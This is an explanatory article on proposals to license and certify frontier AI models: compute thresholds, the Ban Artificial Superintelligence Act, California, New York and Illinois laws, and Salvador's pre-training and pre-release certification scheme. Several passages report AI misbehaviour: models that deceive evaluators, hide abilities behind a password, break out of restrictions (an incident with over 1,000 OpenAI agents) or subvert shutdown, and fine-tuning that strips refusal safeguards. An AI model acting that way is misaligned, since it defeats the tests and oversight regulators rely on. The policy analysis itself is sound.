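# Licensing and certification of AI models, and the regulation of fine-tuning

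## What licensing a model means, and why fine-tuning complicates it

Licensing of AI models is a proposed form of regulation that would require companies by law to get official permission before training a powerful model, releasing one, or both. Such a licence is different from the copyright licence that comes with a downloaded model. Governments already require official permission in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, as *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) noted when it raised the idea for AI. Most proposals would apply only to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, though each bill or law defines them differently.

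AI models are awkward to license because anyone who has a copy of one can change how it behaves, sometimes for a few hundred dollars, without telling any official.

### One model, from training to modification

For example, within weeks of Meta announcing its language model LLaMA in February 2023, the public had obtained the model and made altered versions of it.

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes how a frontier model is made. The developer first needs a computing cluster, owned or rented, which typically has thousands of specialised chips. The model it starts on this cluster consists of random numbers and has no abilities. During training, the developer's software runs through a vast collection of text, has the model guess each next word or part of a word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right guess more likely. After enough rounds, the model can write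 software or pass the bar exam.

The finished numbers are the model's weights. They determine how the model behaves, and whoever has them can run it and alter it. Policymakers gauge the effort of producing them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Anderljung and colleagues put the cost of producing the most advanced models of 2023 at tens of millions of dollars. Running a finished model costs far less, so many more people can afford to misuse a dangerous model than to make one.

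A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and let people use the model through a website or an API, which lets other programs send it requests. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Meta gave LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied for them, but within a week users had posted the weights on several websites in breach of Meta's terms.

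In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University tried to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600 by fine-tuning LLaMA. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on far less data than the original training used. It is cheap because it starts from working weights instead of random ones. The Stanford team trained LLaMA to imitate sample answers from one of OpenAI's models and called the result Alpaca. It was a rough copy, and later research suggests that the method does not reproduce the larger model's abilities. The team eventually took Alpaca offline, citing cost and safety, but the code and instructions for repeating the work stayed on GitHub, a public site for sharing software.

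Meta is the original developer here, the Stanford team is a modifier, and Alpaca is a derivative model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses the terms "upstream" and "downstream" developers. Many modifiers do useful and harmless work, such as adapting a general model for healthcare, and original developers lack the staff and specialist knowledge to do all of it themselves. AI companies also let customers fine-tune models that stay on the company's own servers. The company can then refuse a job or withdraw access, but it can do neither once someone has downloaded the weights.

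### Four powers that go by the name of licensing

People who call for "licensing" of AI may mean any of four powers, which differ considerably in what an official can decide and when.

Registration is the mildest requirement. A developer would have to tell an authority that it was training or releasing a large model, but wouldn't need the authority's approval. The authority would learn who is building what. Anderljung and colleagues consider this valuable in itself, because regulators who know little about an industry tend to target the wrong things.

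Certification is a formal finding that a model, a process or a person meets a standard. A farmer without an organic certificate can still sell carrots but may not call them organic. Certification of AI could likewise be voluntary and serve to reassure customers. If a law forbade releasing a model without a certificate, the certificate would in effect be a licence. Licensing and certification can also be combined in confusing ways. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a draft bill in the US House of Representatives under which a federal official would license the private organisations that audit AI developers, but the models themselves would not need a licence.

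When an activity requires a licence in the strict sense, it is forbidden until an official allows it. The applicant has to produce the evidence, as a learner driver does by passing a test. A driving licence attaches to a person, while the approval of a medicine attaches to a product. Anderljung and colleagues note that an AI licence could attach either to the company or to the particular activity it wants to carry out. The authority can also revoke a licence, which gives it power over the company for as long as the company wants to stay in business.

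The last power is to block a product that needed no prior approval. The product is lawful until the government objects, and the government has to make the case, as when a regulator orders a faulty toaster off the shelves. US senators were negotiating a bill of this kind in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government could stop the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and that the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The government would need evidence to support such a decision. According to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprinted Reuters report, the negotiators were also debating whether the commerce secretary should be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test the products.

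The last two powers differ in practice when the authority is slow, short of staff or unsure. Until it decides, the developer can't release the model under a licensing regime but can under a blocking power. A late block still does some good if the model runs on the developer's own servers, because the company can switch it off. It does almost none for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

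### How licensing entered the debate in 2023

The idea reached a wide public in May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he proposed that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capability. He wanted companies to test such models internally and externally before release, a broad group of experts to keep the standards up to date, and governments to consider how licensing could work across borders. Registration would have been a much weaker requirement than licensing, since OpenAI could have proceeded once it had filed the paperwork. Altman's support later weakened. Fortune (2025) contrasted his 2023 call for a federal agency to license and audit models with his return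 to the Senate two years later, when he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

Anderljung and colleagues published the fullest early case that summer. Their white paper lists 24 authors, some of them employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and includes a disclaimer that not every author endorsed every claim. They start from three difficulties. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model without its developer expecting or noticing them. Users keep finding ways around the safeguards meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Models also proliferate through open release, theft or imitation, so one developer's mistake can put a dangerous ability in the hands of people no regulator can reach. Their examples of proliferation include LLaMA and Alpaca.

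They then consider increasingly strict ways of making developers follow safety standards. Voluntary certification could help establish standards, but they expect it to be insufficient for frontier models. A supervisory authority could go further by publicly naming violators, fining them or barring them from the market. This enforcement comes only after a violation, which is their reason for considering a licence.

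They distinguish a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop one. The first resembles drug regulation, where a company may sell a medicine only after proper testing. The second is less common, and they give several reasons for wanting it as well:

- Thieves can steal a model, or an insider can leak it, before the developer has released anything.
- Developers use new models internally and try them out on small groups, so that the boundary between development and deployment is blurry in practice.
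- A company might never release a model at all, and instead use it to produce inventions that it then sells.

A development licence could require good security against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. Two US precedents are the rules for experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before test flights, and for dangerous pathogens and toxins, whose holders must register with the government, vet the people with access and submit to inspections.

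The paper is more cautious about licensing than its reputation suggests. It supports licensing only for the riskiest activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker measures look inadequate, and it says that licensing the models of 2023 might impose burdens out of proportion to the danger. It warns that rules could harden too early, that regulators who know less than the companies they oversee could end up serving them, and that established firms could gain an advantage over newcomers. It also acknowledges that its definition of a frontier model is too imprecise for a statute. Its judgement that the time for licensing had not yet come does not settle the matter now, because the models of 2026 are much more capable. Its arguments about regulatory capture and the advantage to established firms are less dated, since they depend more on institutions than on what the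 models can do.

In September 2023, sooner than academics had advised, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework for an AI law. Its first item was a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body. In the text from Senator Blumenthal's office, the regime covers companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and the oversight body could audit it. This is considerably broader than what Anderljung and colleagues had in mind, because GPT-4 was already on the market and facial recognition systems are not frontier models. The framework also has no provision for people who modify a model that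 someone else has licensed. It remained an outline, and Congress did not enact it.

As of December 2026, no US federal law requires a licence to train or release a model, export controls aside. An executive order set up voluntary federal reviews, as Mollenkamp reported in June. Senate talks on a blocking power had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A much more demanding bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would in effect require a federal permit for work on advanced AI, but Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, thought it unclear whether moderate Democrats would support it.

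### What an approval covers

Someone has to test a model before a regulator can approve it, and the results apply only to the weights tested. This is true even if the licence names the company, because the company's case for release still depends on those results. Once the weights are public, people unknown to the regulator can change them, and the test results no longer apply to the versions in circulation.

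If a regulator had licensed LLaMA for open release in February 2023, Meta would have held the licence and been responsible for meeting its conditions. A month later, a university team fine-tuned LLaMA to produce Alpaca, a model with different weights, for less than $600. The regulator could treat Alpaca as LLaMA with minor changes, but then the licence would cover a model that no official had seen. If it required a new approval for Alpaca, it would have to require one for every other altered copy, and there would be no obvious limit to the number of applications. Revoking Meta's licence would not help either, because the existing copies would remain in circulation.

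In Smith's example, Microsoft obtains a licence for a data centre, then OpenAI obtains one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. He adds that a licence could require the developer to monitor the deployed model's inputs and outputs. A developer can do that on its own servers, but it cannot monitor a copy running on someone else's machine, and none of the three licences applies to the person running that copy.

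According to Williams and colleagues, modifiers can raise a model's risk by making it more capable or by weakening its safeguards. For instance, the original developer might train a model to refuse questions about acquiring chemical weapons, and a modifier might then train it to answer them. Modifiers can raise the risk without intending harm, because criminals can also use a skill that was improved for a legitimate purpose. Modifiers also use scaffolding, which is software around the model that lets it use tools or work through a task in steps. Scaffolding can make a model more capable without changing any of the weights the regulator approved.

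Neither the modifiers nor the original developer know enough to vouch for the modified model. Williams and colleagues point out that modifiers often lack the information about the underlying model they need to judge the risk of their changes. The original developer cannot foresee every change that others will make. Modifiers are also numerous, are spread around the world, and range from hobbyists to large corporations.

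The first approval still has some value. Someone with $600 to spend on modifying a model starts from whatever the original developer released, and Alpaca fell short of the model it imitated, so a regulator who controls the first release still has some control over later versions. But the regulator has to use that control before the weights are released, and to use it well would have to assess both the model and what others could turn it into.

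## What would need a licence: compute, capability and company tests

If regulators have the best chance of acting before a model's release, developers need to know early, ideally before training starts, whether their next model needs a licence. Lawmakers and scholars have proposed deciding this by the amount of computing used to train the model, whether it has specified dangerous abilities, or the size of the company. Enacted laws tend to combine these tests.

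### Training compute

A developer can work out a model's training compute in advance from two figures that it has to choose anyway. One is the number of parameters, which are the individual numbers that make up the weights. The other is the number of tokens, the words and parts of words in the training text. The standard estimate is:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training. Making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for those models the formula counts only these "active" parameters.

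A model with 200 billion active parameters and 100 trillion training tokens therefore takes:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^14) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

This is slightly above 10^26, a common threshold in US bills. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, used it. So does S. 2938, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025, two years after their one-page licensing framework. According to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket, S. 2938 would create a federal testing programme in the Department of Energy and fine violators at least $1 million a day. Officials could change the compute definition by rule if Congress approved. The bill's text, in ETO AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), counts anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system as a developer, and counts open-source release as deployment. A draft from Senator Marsha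 Blackburn includes a similar programme. According to the Office of Sen. Blackburn, no developer could deploy an advanced system before meeting the programme's requirements. These include taking part and providing information on request, which is less demanding than having to pass a test.

Compute appeals to legislators because it is measurable, the developer knows it before any testing, and few companies can afford to reach 10^26 operations. The threshold is a proxy for danger, and nobody thinks that models become dangerous at exactly that point. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) accept the use of proxies, which are common in law, but argue that training compute is becoming a worse one.

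Better algorithms are part of the reason. If a new training method produces the same capabilities with half the compute, a model as capable as the one above needs only 6 × 10^25 FLOP and falls below the threshold.

Distillation, which means training a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, has a similar effect. The Stanford team did this with Alpaca, though companies now do it with far more data and better results. The formula counts the computing used to train the small model but not the computing used to train the larger one.

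Extra computing done while a model is in use is even harder to fit into a test based on training compute. Shortly after the veto of SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers and does better the longer it reasons. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell outside SB 1047. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, or 4 × 10^11 FLOP for the example model. If a user lets that model write 100,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000, the answer takes a hundred times as much computing and may be much better, but the model's training compute stays the same. Running dozens of small models side by side on one task may also improve the answer without changing their training compute.

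Even the training figure is less definite than the formula suggests. A statute would have to settle questions such as these:

- Does the computing that generates artificial training data count?
- If a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, does the lost work count?
- Does an experimental technique count if it made the model no better?
- If a model goes on learning after release, does all its later use count as training?

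When legislators first took up compute thresholds, about 99% of a model's training compute went into the initial pass over text. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that later stages of training used 10 to 20% of the total. A company near the threshold would have a motive to count compute in whichever way kept it below, and a regulator who suspected this would have to audit the company's training records.

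A fixed threshold also becomes too broad as computing gets cheaper, because a level that only a handful of frontier models reach today will be reached by many ordinary ones later. SB 1047's sponsors responded by adding a second condition, that the computing must have cost at least $100 million. Compute seems good enough for deciding which developers should have to talk to a regulator, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a particular model is safe to release. A licensing law that relied on it for both would miss models like o1-mini.

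### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most ambitious US bill to regulate AI systems by their dangerous abilities is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House), which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. It would treat AI systems in three ways.

| System | How the bill identifies it | Consequence |
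|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Permanent ban |
| System with a "precursor" trait | Shows any one of six listed characteristics | Ban on developing, possessing, funding or deploying it |
| Advanced AI | 10^25 or more operations in training | Immediate pause, then federal permission |

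The definition of superintelligence used here comes from the bill as introduced, as reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It is somewhat narrower than the one in the one-page summary the sponsors had circulated earlier. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, along with any system that someone could easily modify to do so. The modification clause would have mattered a great deal for open-weight models, because it would have made the original developer responsible for a change that someone else might make.

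The precursor traits are characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. They include the capacity to:

- automate AI research and development, or greatly accelerate it
- get around restrictions and hack into computers
- help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

The hacking and research traits come from the libertarian magazine Reason, which quoted the bill in November, and the others come from Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). When the sponsors announced the bill on 3 September, they said it would also ban the ability to subvert shutdown commands, according to the Office of Sen. Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The ban on deploying a system with any of the traits also covers use inside the company that built it.

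The pause has a much lower compute threshold than the 10^26 operations in other bills. The example model's training compute is twelve times the limit, and a model with 100 billion active parameters would reach the limit after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The pause would end once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. A president or Congress hostile to the industry, or to the department, could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty.

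Stan reports that after the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Developers would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. This part of the bill is licensing in the strict sense, and it covers both the company and the product. The department, with an expert advisory board, would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. It would also work with the State Department towards international agreements on a ban.

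Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors' summary calls the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. If the bill has not passed when that Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Casar has since spoken of a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI.

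### Would the bill ban today's models?

Del Schlangen, writing in Reason, objects that the bill punishes systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This is a weak general objection because every licensing regime does the same. Aircraft, for example, must be certified before they have caused any harm. Schlangen also argues, more specifically, that the precursor list already describes the models that frontier companies sell, and the evidence on research automation mostly supports this.

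If "automate" means carrying out the whole research process without human involvement, current models don't qualify. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (30 November 2026) describes AI agents that write code and run experiments while people still set the priorities and judge the results. But the bill also covers systems that "greatly accelerate" research. In November, the evaluation group METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own research work probably explained most of the gain. The estimate has a wide range, from about 1.3 to 3 times as fast (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

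Anthropic's own figures support this. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites the company's report that by August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. In its filing to go public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its internal threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already met it. A prosecutor could easily argue that a doubling counts as "great".

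The sponsors would probably accept this, since their own press release said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. But if most frontier models have a precursor trait, the ban would apply to them whatever the department thought of the company's plans, and the charter system would have few frontier models left to approve. The department's power to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities seems to offer a solution. A developer would then have to show that the ability was gone, which is difficult for something as general as deceiving people.

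The word "possess" extends the ban well beyond developers. On a plain reading, anyone who kept a downloaded copy of an open-weight model with one of the traits would be breaking the law.

Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness in criminal law usually means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, so a developer whose model acquired an ability that nobody could have expected would probably not be liable. But developers now know that larger models tend to be better at hacking and persuasion, so one that trained a larger model would struggle to claim that it didn't foresee those abilities. The recklessness standard is therefore much harsher in combination with the trait list than it would be alone.

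Ball and Ramakrishnan had argued a year earlier that capability triggers also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring the model under the law. The public relies heavily on developers' own tests to learn about the risks, and under the Sanders–Casar bill a test for deception could produce the evidence for a prosecution. Government testing would reduce this problem, and the bill does make the department responsible for monitoring. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that dangerous abilities are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that researchers disagree about which laboratory findings predict real-world behaviour.

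Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for AI regulation, opposed the proposal on the day it was announced. The full text was not yet public (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026), so some of his objections fit the introduced bill better than others. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Marcus supports an AI agency and thinks a pause of some years may be necessary, but he argues that a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI is too broad and would guarantee that the US falls behind. The ban in the introduced bill is still permanent, and it is unilateral at first because it would not wait for the international agreements that the government would have to seek.

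Marcus's criticism that the sponsors are naive about measurement also holds up. Changing "match or exceed" to "exceed" still leaves unclear which tasks to test, which humans to compare against, and how many tasks count as "most". Marcus adds that authoritarians could exploit this vagueness to manipulate the rules, and it would indeed give a department that can close companies a lot of discretion. The complaint that the proposal neglects present risks for hypothetical ones is less persuasive now, because hacking is on the list and the sponsors' case relied on an incident in July in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents broke out of their restrictions.

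As an alternative, Marcus endorses wording by Anthony Aguirre that would let developers build more intelligent, general and autonomous systems only after showing a capable independent authority "with high assurance" that they can control those systems. This is a licence with a very high standard of proof. The bill already contains something similar for advanced AI in general, so the disagreement with Marcus is mainly about whether superintelligence should have a route to approval or be permitted only by a new act of Congress.

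### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these problems of definition by covering developers instead of models. Their sample text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration and say a law could count spending on computing alone.

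They argue partly on practical grounds that the list of frontier companies changes more slowly than the models do, and that legislators with no technical training can understand a budget more easily than a training method. They add that a high spending threshold would exempt start-ups and let a small agency concentrate on five to ten firms.

They also argue that much of the danger comes from how a company operates and which models it owns together, rather than from any one model. A company might guard a powerful training technique so badly that a foreign government steals it. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Or it might own a very capable model that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker one that knows about them, which could be dangerous together even if neither is alone. A rule about individual models would miss these risks. They compare AI developers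 to banks, where a failure of internal process can quickly make a safe product risky.

The paper addresses who should be covered and leaves open what they should have to do, which could range from publishing information to something much stricter. Its company test is weak on fine-tuning, because someone who fine-tunes away an open-weight model's safeguards will never spend anything close to $1 billion. The university team that made Alpaca didn't either. The test could still reach such a model indirectly, by making the original developer consider what others might do with the weights before publishing them. This would not work if the original developer were below the threshold, and better algorithms would make such developers more capable over time.

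Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention mixed designs, in which a company falls under the law because of a model's characteristics, but the duties apply to the whole company. US states have taken roughly this approach.

### What California, New York and Illinois cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, including the developer's own later fine-tuning. A company that trains one is a frontier developer, and it is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. If the company behind the example model had annual revenue of $300 million, it would have to publish a report on the model at release and tell the state about serious safety incidents. At $600 million, it would also have to publish a framework explaining how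 it manages catastrophic risks.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's, and the main duties now fall on large frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million, as The Paypers (2026) reports in *New York RAISE Act*.

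Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, also places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers. It requires more of them than the other two do, with annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

None of these laws requires a licence. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Even an Illinois audit checks the company rather than authorising the model.

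Because these states measure revenue rather than research spending, a laboratory that had raised several billion dollars from investors and sold nothing would escape the duties they reserve for large developers, though it would easily meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's test. Such a laboratory might be the kind that uses a powerful model internally for a long time before releasing anything.

### How wide to draw the definition

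A broad definition causes few problems when covered companies only have to publish documents, but far more when they need permission. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that wanted licensing for frontier AI, found this in 2023. It proposed a definition with several alternative criteria, including scores on capability tests and a training set of more than a trillion tokens, and expected the rules to affect only a few companies.

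Critics pointed out that the definition would include Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and potentially everything that people had built from it. A search for the name on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, returned 3,276 results. One critic read the proposal as requiring government review for each of them, and soon for hobbyists who adapt image generators too. Training the largest Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 2 trillion tokens took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold.

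The Center replied that its definition set out which models officials would have authority over, not which ones they would restrict. It wanted a broad definition because nobody can predict exactly what a model will be able to do before training it, so a narrow one might leave out a model that turned out to be dangerous. Clearly harmless models would get a fast-track exemption, and existing open-source models would be exempt altogether.

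This argument has some merit, but an exemption that people have to apply for is still a burden. A company with lawyers can fill in the form in an afternoon, but a student who wants to fine-tune a model over a weekend may not bother, or may break the law without knowing it. The Center accepted part of the criticism. It dropped the criterion based on training data, added people working with the large companies' models to its statement of who would be affected, and planned a tiered system in which developers of less capable models would only have to report them.

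Tiers would remove most of the burden on harmless work, but they would also remove some of the early warning the broad definition was meant to provide. If a model in the reporting tier proved more dangerous than officials had expected from its compute or test scores, they would know who made it but would have had no chance to refuse permission, and its weights might already be public.

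## How approval before training and before release would work

Officials can refuse permission only where a law requires the developer to stop and wait for it. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes two such points for large models, one before training and one before deployment, and describes the paperwork for both. Cole Salvador, then a Harvard undergraduate, took most of the procedure from US aircraft certification. Other proposals have only one such point, or let developers proceed until officials object.

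### One application, from plan to release

Suppose the developer of the example model, which takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, wants to offer it to the public through a website and an API. Under Salvador's scheme, the developer would deal with a new Federal AI Administration in the Department of Energy. Informal talks would begin while the engineers were still choosing a design. The developer would eventually have to demonstrate that the model is safe, so it would need to know early which features the agency would find hard to accept.

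The developer then reports how much computing it plans to use, including for fine-tuning. A project below 10^26 operations normally needs nothing further, although officials could choose to review one that was just under the threshold or had an unusual design. The example model is above the threshold, so it would probably go to a board of independent machine-learning experts and senior agency officials. The board decides how closely to supervise the project based on the developer's record, the novelty of the design and how soon the developer wants to release the model.

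The application to train has five parts:

- a full description of the model, its training data and its intended use, with trade secrets marked
- a timetable for each stage of training, with the number of operations
- forecasts of how well the model will do on tests at set points during training
- safety measures, including frequent testing, with a margin in case the model turns out more capable than the developer expects
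- security at every site where the developer will train or store the model, strong enough for the kind of thief it is likely to attract

The board can inspect premises and demand whatever it needs to check these claims. If it can't confirm that the forecasts are reasonable, it will probably reject the application. If the board is satisfied, the agency issues a training authorisation, which fixes the design, the timetable, the amount of computing and the permitted data centres.

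During training, which usually takes several months, the agency monitors the run and settles with the developer what requirements the finished model must meet. Officials draw up the list, which Salvador calls the certification basis, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each requirement. Salvador gives examples but not a full list. A model for the general public might need a low enough rate of harmful answers on BBQ, a test of social bias. If the agency learned during training that the model would be able to browse the web by itself, it could also require the model to follow the files that set out which parts of a website automated visitors may access.

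After training, the developer runs the experiments. A test score may be enough to settle a concrete requirement, but an abstract one needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that draws on several kinds of evidence. The agency gets full access to the weights, observes some experiments, and repeats a sample of them, preferably without revealing the sample in advance. Testers should also use whatever methods outsiders could use after release. If the developer plans to publish the weights, or to let customers fine-tune the model through an API, Salvador would have testers consider fine-tuning it themselves to bring out its worst behaviour. The board would then see what a modifier could do before deciding.

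The board can approve the release, ask for more evidence, or find that the model fails a requirement. The developer can respond to a failure by changing the model or narrowing its intended use, for instance by keeping the weights on its own servers. Narrowing the use often takes less work, because the developer must repeat a large sample of the tests after any further fine-tuning.

An approved model comes with a deployment card that states the only conditions under which it can legally be deployed. The certificate needs no regular renewal, but the developer has to keep testing the model with the latest techniques, report incidents and admit inspectors. The agency can fine the developer or suspend or revoke the certificate. If the developer later fine-tunes the model to fix a security flaw, it notifies the agency and may have to repeat some tests while the model stays in service.

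All these later duties fall on the certificate holder, who can do little about a dangerous model once its weights are public. Open release would therefore need a higher standard of proof than release through a website. Salvador treats open release as a separate kind of deployment with its own requirements.

### Judging a model that does not exist yet

When the developer applies to train the example model, the board can examine the data centre, but there is no model to test yet. The board has only a forecast of the model's abilities and the developer's promises about how the developer will respond if the forecast is wrong.

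Before training a large model, a developer can forecast its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fairly reliably. Researchers have found regularities called scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing and data used in training, so the developer can train a few small models and estimate the loss of a much larger one. Predicting the model's abilities from its loss is harder. A regulator wants to know whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, and can't learn that from a loss figure. Some abilities have appeared abruptly as models grew, and Salvador concedes that the available methods may not predict the next ones.

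His solution is to make the developer commit to forecasts in advance and then check them against saved versions of the model, called checkpoints. Say the developer forecasts that the model will score 30 to 40% on a test of hacking skill a third of the way through training, and 60 to 70% at the end. If the model scores 55% at the first checkpoint, the developer has to revise its later forecasts. It also has to regain the board's confidence, either by getting the next forecasts right or by arguing that the new ability is harmless. It doesn't have to explain the surprise, which may be impossible. If the revised forecast for the finished model is 90%, the developer may need stronger security and more safety measures before training continues.

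The board could also pause training. Salvador suggests doing so if a model already matched the best in the world after a third of its training and looked likely to improve much more, or if the new forecasts would have led the board to refuse permission in the first place. The checkpoint tests would include some fine-tuning, because a model partway through its initial training often can't follow instructions well enough for the tests to measure its abilities.

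Salvador argues that developers would have good reason to forecast accurately. Forecasting too high would make them pay for security they didn't need, and forecasting too low would risk a pause. But a developer can avoid both by giving a wide range. A forecast of 20 to 80% is unlikely to be wrong, but it gives the board almost no information. Salvador would accept wide ranges for particularly novel models, narrowing them as training went on, but those are the models the board most needs to know about in advance.

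Authorising a training run is therefore closer to approving a procedure for stopping it than to finding that the model will be safe. The authorisation is useful only if the checkpoint tests detect dangerous abilities and the board is willing to halt the run. Salvador cites a projection that a single run could cost $1 billion by 2027. A board that had approved the plan a few months earlier would be under great pressure to let such a run finish.

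The case for approval before training is stronger on security, because the board can check locks, networks and staff access without knowing exactly what the model will be able to do. Salvador accepts that a regime might start by requiring approval only before release, and add approval before training once models became more attractive to thieves.

### Five difficulties and their remedies

Salvador grades the objections to his own scheme and finds that five need a lot more work before it could succeed.

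The first is secret deployment. A company could get one model certified and offer customers another, or copy a newly trained model and use it internally before the board had ruled. It could also train a model to hide its abilities from anyone who didn't supply a password. Salvador compares this to Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million cars with devices that cut emissions only during laboratory tests, until an employee told regulators in 2015. He recommends legal protection and rewards for whistleblowers, and technical methods of checking what a company's chips have trained. He also expects little cheating, because a company caught once would face a slower and stricter review of its next model. This deterrent would fail if the company believed that one model, used internally, would be so valuable that later approvals wouldn't matter.

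A second difficulty is writing the list of requirements. Aircraft rules can specify how many minutes the emergency lights must last, but AI has no comparable record of accidents to learn from. Officials may overlook a danger or assume that future accidents will be no worse than past ones. A model might also meet every requirement and still do harm through a combination of factors that no requirement covers. Salvador wants governments to start drafting early, invite public comment, and rely on broad principles until they know enough to write specific rules.

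The developer then has to show that the model meets each requirement, which depends on tests that reliably distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. Existing tests are often unreliable, and in some experiments models have deceived the people evaluating them. Salvador calls for more research on testing and for a government collection of private tests that developers cannot prepare for.

The compute threshold also decays, and the figures he cites show how quickly. The computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, and the computing that a dollar buys doubles about every 2 years. In one year, the cost of a given level of performance therefore falls by a factor of:

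2^(12/8) × 2^(12/24) = 2^1.5 × 2^0.5 = 4

Performance that cost $150 million in 2024 would cost about $600,000 in 2028. Salvador cites a similar forecast of $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. An agency would then want to raise its threshold to keep the number of applications manageable, but also to lower it to catch models that had become dangerous with less computing power. Salvador would let the agency adjust the threshold and use several tiers of scrutiny, but neither would enable it to supervise thousands of developers who can each afford a dangerous model.

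The last difficulty is delay, because the government would demand more proof than the company would. Salvador thinks no lead in frontier AI lasts longer than a year, so he proposes saving time by drafting the requirements during training and having the developer submit results as they come in. As reassurance, he notes that the median review of a new drug in the US fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, but an AI model that waited 11 months would be out of date when it was released.

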